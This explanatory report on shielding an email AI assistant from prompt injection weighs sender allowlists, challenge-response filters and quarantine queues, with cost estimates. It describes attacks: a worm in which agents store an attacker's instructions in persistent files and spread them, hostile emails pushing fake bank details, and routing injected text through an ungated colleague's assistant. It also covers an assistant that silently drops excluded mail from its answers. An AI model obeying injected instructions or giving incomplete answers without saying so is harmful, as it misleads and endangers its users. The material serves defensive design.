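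The best evidence for enforced limits comes from outside email. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which AI agents infect each other through shared chat channels. An infected agent writes the attacker's instructions into a file that it loads at the start of every session, then sends them to other agents. According to the August review, the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. The most specific written warning to the agents lowered the success rate only from 65% to 37%. Running each agent in a temporary environment, where it couldn't change its permanent files, reduced the rate to zero.

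An email assistant could have a similar restriction. It could be allowed to read Benbow's message but not to save instructions for later sessions, add contacts or change its own rules. Its replies could leave out quoted text unless Ruth chose to include it, which would make it harder for a hidden prompt to spread.

These limits are somewhat inconvenient for Ruth, because the assistant will sometimes ask about an honest request from Colin. They also don't protect her from a false summary. If the assistant lists Benbow's new bank details as an urgent task, she may still change the supplier records herself. The assistant could reduce that risk by showing the old and new account numbers together, saying that the new one comes only from the email, and telling her to call the number on file.

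## How much useful mail is lost when unknown senders are ignored?

A sender gate would make Ruth's assistant miss every enquiry from a new customer, even though a hostile email might arrive only once a year or never. The size of the loss depends on how much of the mail she wants comes from unknown senders, and on whether she notices that it's missing.

### What goes missing

Customers, job applicants and journalists' sources write to people they have never met. A known-contact rule excludes their messages until the user replies. There may be few such messages, but one of them, such as an order for four staircases, might be worth more than a month of routine mail.

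Automated mail includes receipts, delivery notices and login alerts. Ruth never writes to the no-reply addresses that send these messages, so a rule based on her sent mail would always exclude them. The technology publication TidBITS raised order receipts and mailing-list confirmations as a problem for earlier filters that held back mail from unknown senders. The help site Ask Leo! points out that some services use several From addresses, so adding addresses to an allowlist one at a time only partly solves the problem.

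Some of this loss is welcome, because an assistant that never receives password-reset links can't forward them to an attacker. A developer could keep these emails from the model and have ordinary software alert Ruth when they arrive.

People Ruth knows also write from new addresses. Colin might use his personal account while he is locked out of his work one, or Benbow might change its domain. It makes sense for the gate to exclude these messages, since an impostor would also write from a new address. Brad Templeton's design rules for earlier filters suggest an exception for replies to the user's own mail, even if they come from a different address. Software can often recognise a reply because mail programs copy the original message's identifier into it. Someone who never saw the original would struggle to guess the identifier, but someone with a forwarded copy might have it. A matching identifier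 is therefore a better reason to let the assistant read a message than to let it act on one.

A gate that requires authentication also loses honest mail that fails the checks, such as a forwarded invoice.

### What earlier allowlists lost

Researchers measured some of these losses when email allowlists were a proposed answer to spam. In *Re: Reliable Email*, Garriss, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) simulated allowlists using a month of mail at a corporation with over 80,000 employees and a week of mail at New York University. The lists started empty. Whenever one person sent another a message that the spam filter had accepted, the simulation added each person to the other's list.

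Lists of direct contacts accepted roughly 65% of the corporation's non-spam mail and a little over half of the university's. The rest of the non-spam mail came from senders who weren't yet on the recipient's list.

Those shares are probably too high for someone like Ruth, who already has years of contacts. The corporate data also left out nearly all mail between colleagues, which a gate would normally admit. But the simulation listed a sender after one accepted message, and a safer gate that listed only people Ruth had written to would exclude more mail.

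Garriss and colleagues also tried trusting contacts of contacts. This raised the share of accepted mail by about 10 percentage points at the corporation and 7 at the university. It admitted an extra 26% of the mail from complete strangers at the corporation and 13% at the university. Under such a rule, Benbow could vouch for the architect, but an attacker who took over Benbow's account could vouch for any number of new addresses.

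Other filters deliver mail from strangers who complete a check. Ask Leo!'s *Why I (Still) Don’t Like Challenge/Response Spam Blockers* describes a challenge-response filter, which holds the first message from an unknown sender and replies with a link to the check. If the sender completes it, the filter delivers the message and adds the sender to the allowlist. Otherwise the message stays in quarantine, which the user has to remember to look at.

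Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011), in *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment of a Challenge-Response Spam Filter*, studied a commercial challenge-response filter that protected 19,426 accounts at 47 companies in the second half of 2010. Of the mail that reached inboxes, 94% came from senders already on the recipients' lists. The filter initially held the other 6%, and half of that got through within 30 minutes because the sender solved a visual puzzle. About 0.6% of inbox mail arrived more than a day late.

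The 6% doesn't include wanted mail that nobody released. The product deleted held messages after 30 days, so if an architect ignored the puzzle and the recipient overlooked the daily list of held mail, the enquiry was lost and never counted. People never opened 94% of the challenges that reached a mail server. Most of those were probably replies to spam, but nobody could tell from the companies' logs how many went to real correspondents. Some legitimate senders refuse on principle to answer challenges. Techdirt's *EarthLink To Offer Challenge-Response Anti-Spam E-Mail System* raised this objection when the internet provider EarthLink was planning a challenge-response service.

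Senders released 150,809 messages by solving puzzles, and recipients released another 55,850 from their daily lists. So about 27% of the released messages depended on the recipient noticing them.

*The Effectiveness of Whitelisting* (Erickson, Casado and McKeown, 2008) reports a much smaller loss. Over 120 people used the allowlist service it describes during a two-year period, and the service misclassified less than 1% of legitimate mail. This is compatible with the higher figures because the service also sent challenges, which gave strangers a chance to identify themselves, and the 1% is roughly what was still lost after that. A gate that ignores strangers gives them no such chance. Users found their lists easy to maintain after the initial set-up.

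Isacenkova and Balzarotti also estimated that if the product had discarded messages that failed SPF, it would have lost 0.25% of honest mail, meaning messages whose senders went on to solve the puzzle. Requiring a DMARC pass would lose more, because it would also exclude mail from domains with no DMARC record.

All of these figures are between 15 and 20 years old, and there seem to be no comparable public figures from the 2020s. Unlisted senders may account for a larger share of business email today, because automated mail has probably grown and many colleagues now talk in chat apps. Suped's *How should email senders handle Mailinblack challenge-response filtering?* (2026) advises companies on what to do when they receive a challenge, so challenge-response filters are still in use.

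A company can measure how much useful mail a sender gate would lose before turning it on. Nylas recommends a trial of at least 14 days for agents that send email, in which software records whom the agent would have written to but sends nothing. In a similar two-week trial of a sender gate, software could list the messages the gate would have excluded, and employees could mark the ones they wanted. The assistant would still read strangers' mail during the trial, so the company would want to limit the assistant's actions until it ended. Two weeks could also miss mail from a yearly event such as a recruitment round.

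### Jobs that depend on strangers

The loss varies greatly from person to person. Isacenkova and Balzarotti counted new entries on 9,267 allowlists that changed over two months. About half gained ten addresses or fewer in that time, while 6.8% gained at least one a day and 0.2% gained at least five a day. They didn't record people's jobs, but the spread is what one would expect if a few people dealt with the public and most didn't.

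An engineer or a payroll clerk may go weeks without needing a message from a stranger, so even an internal-domain rule might be bearable for them. But part of a salesperson's job is to hear from people who have never written before. Similarly, for outgoing mail, Nylas recommends a list of approved recipients for agents that write to colleagues or known customers, but warns that the list would block valid messages from a sales tool that writes to any prospect.

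Customer support would lose some useful mail. A company can list its customers' domains, but a customer who writes from a personal account would still look like a stranger. Recruitment would lose more, because job advertisements invite strangers to write and almost every applicant is new. The company could give applicants a separate address and let an assistant with no access to other mail read what arrives there.

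The problem is harder for journalists, because a source who is afraid of an employer may open a new account just to send one message. That sender has no history and may not want to create any, so a gate that admits only known contacts would exclude the kind of message the journalist most needs. A challenge could also scare the source away. But a journalist's mailbox may contain the names of other sources, so an attack on the assistant could do serious harm.

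### When is a gate worth its cost?

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Ruth receives 100 wanted messages a week, 20 of them from new senders. The gate keeps those 20 from her assistant, so she handles them herself, which takes 40 minutes a week at two minutes each. If an hour of her time costs the company $30, the gate costs $20 a week, or $1,000 over 50 working weeks.

The benefit is the expected loss that the gate prevents:

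```
yearly saving = (chance of a successful attack without the gate
                 − chance with the gate) × damage
```

Suppose a successful attack would cost the company $100,000, and the gate lowers the yearly chance of one from 3% to 0.5%. The remaining 0.5% is the chance of an attack that passes the gate, such as one from a trusted supplier's hijacked account. The gate saves an average of 2.5% of $100,000, or $2,500, a year, so it is worth having.

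The gate isn't worth using if it saves less than $1,000 a year. To save that much, it must lower the yearly chance of an attack by at least one percentage point if an attack would do $100,000 in damage, or by at least five points if it would do $20,000.

The next table keeps the saving at $2,500 and the handling time at two minutes per message, but changes the person.

| Person | New senders a week | Yearly cost of the gate | Is the gate worth it? |
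|---|---|---|---|
| Executive whose time costs $150 an hour | 2 | $500 | Yes |
| Ruth | 20 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Salesperson whose time costs $30 an hour | 60 | $3,000 | No |
| Ruth, if she also misses one order a year worth $4,000 in profit | 20 | $5,000 | No |

One missed order costs four times as much as all the time Ruth spends handling strangers' mail. Limiting the assistant to known senders is therefore much cheaper if she reliably sees the excluded messages.

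The chance of an attack is the least certain number. The experiments on email agents measured how often an attack works once someone sends it, but they are little help in estimating how often anyone will send one to a small staircase company. The FBI's fraud figures give some idea of the possible damage, but they cover only frauds that people reported.

Multiplying probability by damage also treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A small company that couldn't survive losing $100,000 might sensibly pay more than $1,000 a year to avoid the risk.

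### Answers that leave out excluded mail

The first three rows of the table assume that Ruth knows which messages she has to handle herself. But suppose she asks, "Has anyone enquired about staircases this week?" The assistant searches the mail it is allowed to read, finds nothing and answers no. The architect's enquiry is in her inbox, but after that answer she has no reason to look there.

This silent omission does more harm than a slow or incomplete service that tells users it is incomplete. If an assistant that can't read strangers' mail reports "no enquiries", it sounds as if there are none in the whole mailbox, when the assistant has checked only mail from trusted senders.

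Ignoring unknown senders also causes wrong answers to questions about totals and the latest version of something. Benbow's new bookkeeper might send a corrected invoice from an address that Ruth has never written to. Under a known-contact rule, the assistant would give Ruth the old amount and cite a genuine message from Benbow as its source. Missing mail can also affect the assistant's actions. It might confirm a delivery date because it found no objections, even though a site manager had objected that morning from an unknown address.

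Some older filters sent an automatic rejection when they blocked a message. In the corporation that Garriss and colleagues studied, most reports of wrongly blocked mail came from outsiders who had received one. A gated assistant produces no rejection because the mail server has delivered the message normally, so neither the architect nor Ruth has any sign that something is wrong.

### Keeping strangers' mail visible

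The simplest remedy is a notice that something is missing, like the one Copilot shows. Since July, according to Microsoft (2026), Copilot has shown the same message whether a company's policy has excluded external email, excluded a confidential file, stopped a web search or blocked a prompt containing sensitive data. The message may include a link to more information, but Ruth apparently can't tell from it that the missing item is an email or who sent it.

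If a vague notice appears under most answers, Ruth will probably stop noticing it, as people do with external marks. A notice such as "Three messages from unknown senders match your question," with a link that opens them in her mail program, would be more useful. Ordinary search software can find and count the matches without passing their text to the language model. An attacker could fill an email with common words so that it matched many questions, but that would only get Ruth to look at the message.

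Software, rather than the model, should add this notice to the answer, because a hostile message that got past the sender check might contain instructions to leave it out.

A queue for first-time senders puts all the excluded mail in one place. Twenty messages a week is about four each working day, which Ruth could check in the morning and after lunch. If she doesn't check regularly, mail could wait for days. Isacenkova and Balzarotti found that when a sender hadn't solved the old filters' puzzle within about four hours, the message usually waited for the user, who took between four hours and three days on average to release it. That delay might be acceptable for a job application but not for a warning about a stolen password. How checking such a queue differs from checking a spam folder is a question raised on Ask Leo!. Ruth's mail provider has already removed most of the spam, so a larger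 share of the queue deserves her attention.

Sending challenges would shorten the queue but do little against a targeted attack. Isacenkova and Balzarotti point out that an attacker who writes to a particular victim can solve the puzzle. Challenges also go to the wrong address when a spammer has forged the sender's. Only 49% of the challenges in the study reached a mail server that accepted them. A modern system could avoid most misdirected challenges by sending them only to authenticated senders.

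When Ruth releases a message from the queue, the software should ask whether to admit only that message or all future messages from the sender too.

A quarantined model, which has no tools, could also summarise the queue. If it read one stranger's message at a time, with none of the company's files or other mail in its context, a hostile message could distort only its own summary, and there would be no confidential data for the model to leak. Only Ruth should see these summaries, because the assistant that sends mail could follow a stranger's instructions if a summary repeated them.

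In the invented calculation, if summaries cut Ruth's handling time from two minutes to 20 seconds per message, she would spend under seven minutes a week on the 20 messages. The gate's yearly cost would fall from $1,000 to about $167. She would also be much less likely to overlook the order for staircases. She would still have to open the original message before relying on a summary, since the summary might be false.

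A company can also restrict senders only for the people whose mailboxes an attacker could use to do the most damage. Office 365 IT Pros suggests this for Copilot, partly because some companies will object to losing valuable information from trusted partners. This exempts the sales team, but the people at highest risk often hear from strangers too, as journalists and executives who deal with investors do.

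If the sender gate covers only a few people, such as executives, an attacker can also bypass it by getting a salesperson's ungated assistant to copy hostile text into an internal message to one of them. The company would need to restrict what the salesperson's assistant can send, even if that assistant can read all mail.
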